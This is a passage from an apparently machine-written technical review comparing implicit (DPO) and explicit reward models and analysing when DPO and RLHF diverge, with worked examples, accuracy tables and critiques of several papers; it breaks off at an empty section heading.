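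With an accuracy of 2%, far below the 50% in Theorem 2, the implicit reward ranked nearly every paraphrased pair in the wrong order. The formula for ρ allows this when responses have several tokens, but the choice of phrases may have contributed. Two of the four rejected phrases in the training data begin with "My", and so do both paraphrases of agreement. Training makes responses less likely to begin with "My", which lowers the implicit reward of "My response would be certainly". The paraphrases of disagreement begin with "I", and no training phrase does.

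If that is what happened, the result still clearly shows reliance on individual tokens, since one shared word outweighed the meaning of the sentence. But the exact figure then depends on the choice of paraphrases. The test is also unusually simple, because agreement is always the chosen response and a reward model can identify it without using the prompt.

### Tests with chat and mathematics data

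For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six instruction-tuned Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs of UltraFeedback chat responses and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

To create token-level shifts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the responses in 200 UltraFeedback test pairs with as little overlap in wording as possible, and also translate them into French and Spanish. The paraphrases seem good. The researchers accepted 39 of the 40 they checked by hand, and GPT-5 mini flagged 9 of all 400 as possibly changing the meaning. The other test pairs came from RewardMATH and from the math and code parts of RewardBench.

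The training data determines which test sets count as domain shifts. Mathematics and code are new domains for the reward models trained on chat. Chat and code are new domains for the models trained on RewardMATH, and RewardBench's mathematics pairs count as a token-level shift for those models. The table gives accuracies averaged over the six language models and three seeds.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
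|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward is more accurate under both token-level shifts, and the implicit reward is more accurate in new domains after training on chat. Razin and colleagues take this as confirmation of their analysis, which predicts explicit rewards to do better when the wording changes but not to do particularly better when the subject changes. The results for individual test sets are less consistent.

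| Test pairs | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Math-trained, explicit | Math-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
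| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

### How well the chat results fit the explanation

After chat training, rewriting the responses did not lower the implicit reward's accuracy more than the explicit reward's overall, which suggests that implicit rewards don't depend more on exact wording. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation, which replaces nearly every word, lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3. The accuracy gap between the two rewards was 10.6 points on ordinary test pairs and averaged 6.3 after rewriting.

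Razin and colleagues attribute the gap on ordinary pairs to a token-level shift already present in them. A new UltraFeedback response resembles the training responses in structure and meaning but is worded differently. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, deliberately changing the wording should widen the gap.

Because guessing already scores 50%, a drop in accuracy can understate how much a reward has lost. Paraphrasing removed nearly half of the implicit reward's advantage over guessing and about a quarter of the explicit reward's. With translation, however, the implicit reward lost less than a quarter of its advantage in each language, while the explicit reward lost more than a third. The implicit rewards may have partly learned cues that survive translation, such as the length or layout of a response.

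The strongest evidence comes from the models trained on mathematics. The two kinds of reward are equally accurate on new RewardMATH pairs, but the explicit reward is 47 points more accurate on RewardBench's mathematics pairs and was ahead in all 18 comparisons. Training on RewardMATH seems to have harmed the implicit reward on the RewardBench pairs, since the chat-trained version ranks 73.7% of them correctly.

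It is unclear what the explicit reward learned in that case. It is more accurate on RewardBench's mathematics pairs than on held-out pairs from its own dataset, which is unusual for a shifted test. Correct and incorrect solutions may differ in the same conspicuous way in both datasets, such as in their format. The explicit reward would then have generalized from another kind of superficial difference.

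### The advantage in new domains

After chat training, the implicit reward's lead of about 10 points in new domains comes from two test sets. The implicit reward is 22.4 points ahead on RewardBench mathematics and 7.6 ahead on code, but the two rewards are tied on RewardMATH. Subject matter doesn't easily explain the tie, because both mathematics sets test whether a reward model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

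After mathematics training, the implicit and explicit rewards both average close to 50%, but on code the implicit reward ranks 74.0% of pairs correctly and the explicit reward 60.4%. On the chat pairs, both score slightly below chance.

The implicit reward thus does better on code after either kind of training. Many of RewardBench's code pairs differ in only one or two tokens, so a score that depends on individual tokens may suit them. Razin and colleagues don't commit to an explanation. They say other factors probably affect generalization too, and leave open whether implicit rewards are consistently better in some settings.

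They also compared the size of the reward margins, regardless of which response scored higher, after adjusting for the scale of each reward. The explicit margins were larger on average in all six rows of the first table above. After chat training, for example, the average margin on new UltraFeedback pairs was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. This matters because reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a reward model gives most responses similar scores.

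### Ruling out other differences

The two kinds of reward differ in more than their dependence on tokens, so Razin and colleagues checked whether another difference could cause the gap. Their Hamiltonian cycle experiment addressed one candidate, the difficulty of generating answers, and two more candidates follow from the definitions of the rewards.

The first is the reference model. They trained an implicit reward without one. Like the standard implicit reward, it was less accurate than the explicit reward when the wording changed and at least as accurate in new domains. Swamy and colleagues tested a similar "local" reward and also found it less accurate than an explicit one.

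The other possible explanation is that only the implicit reward uses representations from the middle of a response, which might be misleading because they don't yet reflect the response's full meaning. To test this, Razin and colleagues trained an explicit reward model on the average of the representations of all tokens in the response. It behaved like the standard explicit model.

Both controls used a single language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback. The researchers also accept that intermediate representations could matter when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response.

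The results for a third kind of reward model, the explicit generative reward model, are at least as informative. This model receives the prompt, the response, and then a question about whether the answer is correct, and its reward is the probability of the token "Yes". Like an implicit reward, it uses the unembedding matrix and a token probability. But the token is always the same, so the wording of the response affects the reward only through the representation at the end of the question.

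| Training data | Test | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

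The generative model's results are close to the explicit model's nearly everywhere, and it also ranked all the paraphrased phrases of agreement correctly. Its reward also comes from token probabilities, so the problem arises from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens rather than from using token probabilities in general.

### Why Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data

Lin and colleagues found that implicit and explicit rewards were equally accurate on average on new pairs from the training dataset, while Razin and colleagues found the explicit reward more than 10 points ahead for chat. The results disagree less on UltraFeedback, the dataset both groups used. On it, Lin and colleagues also found the explicit reward ahead by 2.7 and 2.6 points with the two Gemma models, although the two rewards were level for Mistral-7B. The rest of the disagreement probably comes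 from how the two groups trained their models.

| | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback training pairs | about 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 explicit, 2 implicit | 5 for both |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ explicit, 10⁻⁶ implicit | 10⁻⁶ for both |
| β | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| How they made the comparison fair | tuned each kind for accuracy on held-out pairs | checked that both kinds had similar training loss and accuracy |
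| Explicit accuracy on new pairs | 77.5% to 82.5% | 75.2% |
| Implicit accuracy on new pairs | 74.8% to 81.7% | 64.6% |

With 50 times as many pairs, the explicit reward is only a few points more accurate, while the implicit reward gains between 10 and 17 points. The language models also differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the result fits the implicit reward's reliance on individual tokens. A larger dataset contains more ways of saying the same thing, so fewer test responses are worded in a way that training never covered. The result fits equally well with the claim by Swamy and colleagues that an implicit reward needs more data because it is harder to learn.

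Overfitting is another possibility, since Razin and colleagues' chat models fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.04. If long training on few pairs harms implicit rewards more than explicit ones, the later experiments would exaggerate the gap. However, Razin and colleagues varied the learning rate and β for their largest model and saw the same pattern. Training both kinds of reward on datasets of increasing size, tuned separately at each size, would show how much of the gap remains.

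The two studies also seem to disagree about unfamiliar data. In the earlier one, the explicit reward nearly always did better, but Lin and colleagues mostly moved between datasets of chat and question answering. By the later study's definitions, much of this is closer to a token-level shift than to a new domain. Their response-shift test is the most similar to the paraphrase test, and the explicit reward did better in both.

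The two studies still conflict directly on mathematics and code. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs, and the implicit reward scored 71.7%. In the later study, the implicit reward did better on both, with 73.7% on mathematics and 83.0% on code. Those scores aren't far from its earlier result, but the explicit reward scored much lower than before on mathematics, at 51.3%, and somewhat lower on code, at 75.4%. The explicit models trained on 2,000 chat pairs may not have seen enough data to judge mathematics. If so, the implicit reward's advantage in new domains could shrink or reverse with a larger training set, so it would be risky to choose an implicit reward for that advantage alone.

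### Paraphrases as a wider problem, and possible remedies

Explicit rewards are also sensitive to wording, losing 6.5 points under paraphrasing. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to search for such failures. The method computes how strongly each token in the two responses affects the difference between their rewards, and GPT-4o then rewrites the most influential tokens without changing the meaning. This repeats until the reward model reverses its preference, up to 15 times. The method only needs the gradient of the reward with respect to the input, so one could also apply it to an implicit reward. As a remedy, the paper uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden representations down into a larger number of separate features.

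The wording of the prompt can also affect the reward. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests vision-language reward models, which score a recorded sequence of actions against a written goal. These models often gave the same recording different rewards when the goal was reworded. Stronger rewrites made the problem worse, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning fixed it. This weakness differs from the one in the paraphrase tests, which keep the prompt the same and reword the response.

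The formulas suggest that developers might improve implicit rewards by adding paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses to the training data, so that more of the relevant tokens receive their own updates. The comparison of dataset sizes gives some evidence that this would help, but it is indirect.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes removing the log-softmax, but this would solve only half of the problem. With a fixed backbone, the coefficient ρ would keep only its first part, which is 1 for matching tokens and 0 for all others. A synonym of the chosen response would no longer lose reward, but it wouldn't gain any either. In the four-word example, "certainly" and "never" would still have equal rewards.

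A developer who only needs to rank responses can avoid the problem by training an explicit or generative reward model on the same pairs. This requires an additional training run and loses the convenience of getting a reward from the policy itself.

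## What finite preference data do to the equivalence with reinforcement learning

The wording problem comes from how a language model computes its implicit reward. The data cause a separate problem, because most datasets record one verdict per pair, while the derivation of DPO assumes the share of raters who prefer each response. With only one verdict per pair, DPO and reinforcement learning can lead to different policies even if the language model could give every response any probability.

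### One recorded comparison

Suppose that 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the dataset contained every rater's choice, the average loss on this pair would be

−0.7 · log σ(M) − 0.3 · log σ(−M),

where M is the reward margin. As M grows, the first term falls and the second rises, and their sum is lowest at exactly 0.85. If the dataset contains a single comparison, which A won, the loss is just −log σ(M), and it keeps falling.

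| Reward margin | Loss with all votes (70% to 30%) | Loss with one vote for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 1.507 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 3.000 | 0.00005 |

No choice of β prevents this. With all the votes, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800 if β is 0.1 and by 2.3 if β is 1. With one vote, a larger factor always lowers the loss, whatever β is. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that β can limit how fast training approaches the degenerate solution but can't change which solution it approaches.

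There is also a 30% chance that the one rater prefers B, and then the margin grows without limit in the wrong direction. Asking a few more people helps only partly, because three raters would still all agree on 37% of such pairs, and a unanimous vote has the same effect as a single one.

Having only one verdict per pair does less harm when a model has to treat many similar pairs alike, because votes for and against then balance out and the shared margin settles near the true one. Fisch and colleagues analyse the opposite extreme, where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the margin of every training pair then goes to infinity at every global optimum of the DPO loss. Real training lies between the two extremes, but Fisch and colleagues think it is closer to theirs than one might expect, since most pairs have one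 or a few annotations and language models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

### Why the KL penalty loses its hold

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure preference. They show that, under the Bradley-Terry model, both methods maximize

average of log [ p / (1 − p) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

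where p is the probability that a rater prefers the policy's response to a comparison response from the data. On this log-odds scale, going from 50% to 70% is worth 0.85, and so is going from 99% to 99.57%. A preference of 100% is worth infinitely much.

The KL penalty, by contrast, is bounded. For a policy that always gives response A, it is β · log [1/π_ref(A)], which is finite as long as the reference model gives A a nonzero probability. In the two-response example from the first section, the penalty for always answering B was 0.161. An infinite reward outweighs any finite penalty, so the best policy never writes the losing response, however large β is. When a dataset has few votes per pair, many responses that are really preferred 70% or 80% of the time appear to be preferred 100% of the time.

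Azar and colleagues demonstrated this with three possible responses, a, b and c, and a uniform reference model. The dataset had one comparison for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave a a probability of essentially 1 at every value of β they tried. They also report that DPO drives the probability of a response to zero if it never wins a comparison, which must be common in large datasets where most responses appear once. (The comparisons they print for that test don't include c at all. DPO would then leave its score unchanged, so the list is probably a misprint.)

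In practice, developers stop training early, so the size of a margin depends partly on when they stop. The margin is also a poor guide to how strongly people prefer one response, because the loss falls as the margin grows whether the preference is 70% or 99%.

Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss. If each pair has only one preference label and the model is flexible enough, no finite reward minimizes the loss, so the theorem doesn't apply.

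### What a separate reward model changes

An explicit reward model trained on the same single comparison has a loss of the same form, and its optimal margin is also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model still makes RLHF more robust because, in practice, developers regularize it and it ends up underfit, with finite rewards.

Suppose that training leaves the reward model with a margin of 2 between A and B. Reinforcement learning keeps this margin fixed, and its best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(2/β). This factor is 7.4 if β is 1 and 1.2 if β is 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves. DPO has no second stage that balances a finite reward against the penalty, so only incomplete training keeps its policy near the reference model.

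This argument is about common practice and isn't backed by an experiment on language models. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that developers can also stop DPO early. Explicit reward models can also fit their labels very closely. In the chat experiments by Razin and colleagues, both implicit and explicit reward models reached a training loss below 0.04, which corresponds to a typical margin of more than 3. But a developer who trains the reward model separately can check it on held-out pairs before choosing β for the policy.

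### Probabilities that the loss leaves open

Even a finite margin doesn't determine the policy, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. In the following example, A beat B in the only comparison, C appears in no pair, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Implicit reward, policy 1 | Implicit reward, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
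| A (chosen) | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.079 | +0.68 | −1.62 |
| B (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.001 | −3.69 | −5.99 |
| C (in no pair) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0 | +1.53 |

Both policies are 79 times as likely to write A as B, so they have the same reward margin, 4.37, and the same loss, 0.013. But policy 1 nearly doubles the probability of A, the chosen response, while policy 2 cuts it by four fifths and almost always writes C. The implicit reward for C, which is not in the training data, is lower than the reward for A under policy 1 and higher under policy 2, although both policies have perfect accuracy on the training data.

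The two policies differ in their KL divergence from the reference model, which is 0.50 for policy 1 and 1.27 for policy 2. Standard DPO never computes this divergence, since that would require samples from the policy. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also argues that DPO limits how far the ratio of two probabilities moves but not how far each probability moves, and that real datasets almost never contain enough comparisons to make the best policy unique.

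An explicit reward model has a similar gap, because a comparison of A with B doesn't determine its score for C either. That score depends on how the network generalizes. But once C has a score, the RLHF objective has exactly one best policy, and the penalty discourages any increase in C's probability that the score doesn't justify.

Fisch and colleagues describe all the global optima for their extreme case. A policy is optimal in the limit if the total probability of all the rejected responses goes to zero and every chosen response keeps a nonzero probability, however small. The remaining probability can go anywhere, so the optima include policies that put nearly all their probability on text that appears nowhere in the data.

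### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Which of these policies training reaches depends on the language model and the optimizer. To see why the chosen response might lose probability, Fisch and colleagues studied a very simple model that ignores word order and draws every word independently from the same distribution. Each word has a score θ, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ).

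Suppose the vocabulary is "rain", "snow", "is" and "likely", all equally probable at first. The chosen response is "rain is likely" and the rejected response is "snow is likely". The words "is" and "likely" occur equally often in both, so their scores never change. Each DPO update raises the score of "rain" and lowers that of "snow" by the same amount. The table shows what happens with β = 1 as k, the total amount by which each of these two scores has changed, grows.

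| k | DPO loss | "rain is likely" (chosen) | "snow is likely" (rejected) | "rain rain rain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.127 | 2.1% | 0.28% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.86% | 0.016% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.19% | 0.0005% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.004% | below 0.000001% | 96% |

The chosen response becomes slightly more likely at first, then much less likely, while the loss keeps falling. Nearly all the probability goes to a response that repeats the one word that distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one. At k = 5, the implicit reward ranks the training pair correctly, but it is also 10 higher for "rain rain rain" than for "rain is likely".

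Fisch and colleagues prove both tendencies for models of this kind. An upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls during training, and probability moves to responses containing only the most distinctive words. They also find that the chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are similar. Early stopping is therefore a compromise, because the right stopping point for similar pairs may leave very different pairs underfit.

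The chosen response can also lose probability in real language models, even though they take context into account and wouldn't normally write "rain rain rain". Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) credits several earlier papers, including Razin's *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), with showing that even one gradient step on the DPO loss can cause it.

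A fall in a response's probability can be correct, because the ideal RLHF policy lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β log Z(x), the threshold from the first section. If both responses in a pair are worse than what the reference model usually writes, both should become less likely. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Importance of Online Data* that the fall can even be desirable when a dataset contains only mediocre responses, because a network that generalizes well can move probability from them to a better response that the dataset lacks. They also show that without such generalization, DPO can raise the probability of a bad response instead.

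Whether the outcome is good or bad therefore depends on which responses gain the probability that the chosen response loses. The comparison in the dataset doesn't determine this, and the probability of the chosen response alone doesn't reveal it.

### Coverage

Song and colleagues ask which responses a dataset must contain for DPO to find the optimal policy. Their answer uses the concept of coverage, which comes from reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. They assume that the reference model generated the responses in the preference pairs. Global coverage then means that some constant C satisfies

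π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every prompt, every response and every possible policy π. Since some policy always writes y, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C.

A language model normally gives every response a nonzero probability, so a constant C exists, but it's far too large to be useful. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of a hundred tokens, so at least one must have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷⁰ or less, which makes C at least 10⁴⁷⁰. No dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of these responses.

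Song and colleagues prove that global coverage is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that methods such as DPO reach the optimal policy. Local coverage is enough for RLHF, meaning that the coverage condition only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This is because RLHF samples from the policy during training and penalizes the divergence directly, which keeps the policy in the region covered by the reward model's training data.

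A policy can minimize the DPO loss and still do badly on the RLHF objective, even with only three possible responses. Suppose that the reference model writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. Raters like A and B equally, and the dataset contains unlimited comparisons between them. Suppose also that the trained policy gives A and B a probability of 0.05 each and C a probability of 0.9. The probabilities of A and B are both a tenth of what they were, so the reward margin between them is zero, which is correct, and the DPO loss is as low as it can be. But the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the policy can write C and the reference model can't. The RLHF objective penalizes this divergence, so no policy could score lower on it.

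With a real language model, the divergence would be finite but still very large. If the reference model gave C a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the divergence would be about 103, and with β = 0.1 the penalty would be about 10. That is more than the reward difference that corresponds to a 99.99% preference.

The counterexample by Song and colleagues requires rewards to be bounded, so it doesn't rely on infinite margins. They criticize an earlier construction for assuming deterministic preferences and arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward. As Gopalan and colleagues summarize it, the counterexample is an implicit reward that is close to the true reward but belongs to a policy far from the reference model. Comparisons that include the missing responses would remove it, but more votes per pair wouldn't.

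Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce such a policy. The proof shows that a low-loss policy can be very bad, but training starts at the reference model and doesn't pick at random among low-loss policies. If each response had its own score, C's score would stay at zero in the three-response example because it would receive no updates. In a neural network, updates for A and B also affect C, and the outcome is hard to predict.

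Local coverage can also be a demanding assumption because, as Song and colleagues point out, a small KL divergence still allows an individual ratio π/π_ref to be exponentially large. For a response that the policy writes 1% of the time, a divergence of 1 allows a ratio on the order of e¹⁰⁰. RLHF therefore has a guarantee only if the coverage constant for policies near π_ref is moderate.

Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), trains on the preference pairs with the DPO loss but also samples from the policy to penalize its KL divergence from the reference model. The samples don't need labels, so the method needs no reward model. (It is unrelated to the HyPO of Yuan and colleagues.) On summaries of Reddit posts, it had a higher win rate than DPO, with GPT-4 as judge, and stayed closer to the reference model. It also did better than DPO on general chat benchmarks after training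 on UltraFeedback. These results support the idea that controlling the divergence directly is useful, but they don't show that DPO's policies had diverged as far from the reference model as the policy in the counterexample.

### Training the implicit reward to match an explicit one

Fisch and colleagues address the infinite margins by bringing back the explicit reward model but leaving out reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model r on the preference pairs. Then they train the policy so that its implicit reward r̂ reproduces the reward model's margins, by minimizing the average of

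( [ r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ] − [ r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) ] )².

Distillation trains the implicit reward to match a reward model's margin between two responses. If the reward model scores response A 0.85 higher than response B, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward does too, and a larger margin raises the loss. Because the target is finite, β again determines how far the policy has to move from the reference policy.

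The method is almost as simple as DPO. A developer can compute the explicit rewards once before training the policy, and the reward model can be larger than the policy. The responses don't need preference labels, so the policy can learn from more pairs than raters have judged.

Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation produces the same policy as RLHF with the same reward, as long as the training distribution includes all possible pairs of responses. The quality of the reward model also matters, because that model's own loss has no finite optimum if every pair has only one verdict. Distillation gives the policy finite targets, but can't ensure those targets are close to the true margins.

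To guard against a bad reward model, they add pessimism, which means training the policy on a set of plausible reward models to do well, relative to the reference model, even under the least favourable one. They show that adding a KL divergence with its arguments reversed, KL( π_ref ‖ π ), to the loss achieves this. This term becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that the reference model often produces. It is easy to estimate because it only requires samples from the reference model. The term can also be added to ordinary DPO, where it favours finite margins over ever larger ones that barely reduce the loss.

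Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using preference data with a deliberate length bias. They trained an oracle reward model on human preferences and relabelled all the pairs with it. Its labels favoured the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs from the relabelled data, with the longer summary preferred in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. All policies and reward models started from PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. The oracle scored the trained policies' summaries.

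They compared DPO and IPO, an alternative loss by Azar and colleagues that also gives each pair a finite target, with four methods of their own:

- distillation from one reward model
- DPO with the pessimism term
- distillation from one reward model with the pessimism term
- pessimistic distillation from five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases.

Distillation performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data, including a second dataset of helpful dialogue, and significantly better on biased data, particularly with pessimism.

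The experiment shows that an explicit reward model can make training more robust to a misleading pattern in the labels. It is less direct evidence about infinite margins. If they were the main problem with DPO, distillation should help on unbiased data too, since those pairs also have one label each. The tests also score the summaries rather than the implicit reward's ranking of unseen responses. Distillation makes the implicit reward agree with the explicit one on the training responses, but the implicit reward still depends on the policy's token probabilities, so a paraphrase could get a very different score.

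### Whether the optimal policy must prefer the chosen response

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* proposes a different condition, claiming that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response the higher probability in every pair. Equivalently, the true reward margin must exceed βc in every pair, where c is again the reference model's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response. The earlier results on ranking accuracy suggest that many pairs violate this condition, so the equivalence would rarely hold in practice.

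The derivation of DPO doesn't need this condition. It replaces the true reward margin with β(m* + c), where m* is the optimal policy's log-ratio in favour of the chosen response. This identity holds whether m* is positive or negative. The paper acknowledges this in an appendix, stating that the condition is necessary only for the two objectives to be equivalent.

The 70% example contradicts that too. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the RLHF-optimal policy has m* = 8.5 − 20 = −11.5, so it is still about 100,000 times as likely to write the rejected response as the preferred one, and the condition fails. But when the dataset includes all the votes, the DPO loss is lowest at a reward margin of 0.85, which gives the same log-ratio of −11.5.

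The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. The proof calculates the DPO loss from only the votes that the chosen response won. It starts from the RLHF-optimal policy and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The calculated loss falls, so the proof concludes that the RLHF-optimal policy doesn't minimize the DPO loss.

| Reward margin | Loss from votes for the chosen response only | Loss with all votes (70% to 30%) |
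|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (RLHF optimum) | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 1.35 | 0.231 | 0.635 |

Leaving out the other 30% of the votes makes a larger margin always appear to lower the loss, when in fact any move away from the optimal margin raises it. The calculation also never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so it would apply equally to pairs that meet the condition. That contradicts the other half of the theorem, where the paper uses the true vote shares and finds that the RLHF-optimal policy minimizes the DPO loss.

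With finitely many labels, the same response can win every recorded comparison, and the proof shows that the DPO loss then has no finite optimum. This holds whichever response the RLHF-optimal policy prefers.

### What the experiments on the condition show

The paper reports that 45.5% of pairs in a version of UltraFeedback violate the condition when Llama 3 8B Instruct is the reference model and β is 0.1. The reward margin divided by β averages only 0.20, while the reference model's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69. These figures imply an average reward margin of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean raters prefer the chosen response only 50.5% of the time. More likely, the reward scores are on a different scale from the one the formula requires. Correcting the scale would lower the violation rate, though perhaps not by much, because the log-ratios vary so widely.

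The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts γ · [1/π_ref(y⁺) + 1/π_ref(y⁻)] from each pair's reward margin inside the DPO loss, where γ is a constant. The policy then has to favour the chosen response more strongly to reach the same loss. With whole-response probabilities around 10⁻⁵⁰, the subtracted term would be on the order of 10⁵⁰γ, so the experiments presumably use some rescaled version.

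With Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark was 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals don't overlap. The paper used γ = 0.25, which was the best of seven values in a separate test on AlpacaEval 2, so CPO's AlpacaEval result may be slightly inflated.

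In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the dataset. They then ran DPO and CPO on the rest of the dataset and used GPT-4.1 to judge the results.

| Share of data used to spoil the reference model | Pairs violating the condition | DPO, length-adjusted win rate | CPO, length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
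| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO led by 8 to 12 points, much more than with the normal reference model. The paper describes CPO as robust, but its score was 6 to 10 points below the 34.0% it reached with the normal reference model and the same judge. Part of that drop may come from the smaller training set.

The researchers also tried setting the reference model's log-ratio to zero wherever it favoured the rejected response, as Yuan and colleagues did in HyPO. With the normal reference model, this method scored 23.9%, while CPO scored 34.0%. The extra margin therefore does more than cancel the reference model's mistakes.

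These results are useful for anyone who has to start from a poor reference model. A larger required margin keeps the weight of a misordered pair high for longer, which could explain the gains without the theorem. None of the experiments compares DPO's policy with one trained by reinforcement learning, so they can't show when the two methods diverge. If the dataset had enough votes on every relevant pair, any remaining difference between them would have to come from something else, such as a language model that can't represent the true reward.

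## A three-response example in which DPO learns the wrong order

A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some reward functions. If the true reward isn't among them, no setting of the parameters matches the process that produced the data, and statisticians call the model misspecified. DPO then learns the expressible reward that best fits the comparisons in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues show that this reward can rank responses in the wrong order, even with unlimited votes on every pair and no labelling errors.

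### The closest expressible reward

With unlimited votes, minimizing the DPO loss is the same as minimizing

Σ over pairs of n · KL( p* ‖ p̂ ),

where n is how often the dataset compares the two responses, p* is the true share of raters who prefer one of them, and p̂ is the share that the implicit reward predicts. This follows because the loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a term that depends only on the votes.

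If the policy can express the true reward, every divergence can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and which pair DPO fits better depends on the counts.

### Three responses and one parameter

In the example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to

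e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1.

At θ = 0 the policy equals the reference model. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. Apart from a term shared by all three responses, the implicit rewards are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C. C's implicit reward is therefore always halfway between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest.

Suppose that almost all comparisons are between A and C. The true margin is 1, so 73% of raters prefer A. DPO matches this by setting βθ to 1, which means θ = 0.1 if β is 10. But that gives B, the best response, an implicit reward of −1, the lowest of the three. The policy's probabilities are now 0.367 for A, 0.301 for B and 0.332 for C, and its expected reward has fallen from 1.0 to 0.968.

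The reference model produces each of the three responses a third of the time, so poor coverage doesn't explain the wrong order. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage isn't enough for DPO to find the optimal policy, although Song and colleagues had proved that it is. A coverage guarantee only helps if DPO can fit the true preferences closely, and no value of θ fits them closely here.

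### Where the true reward would move the policy

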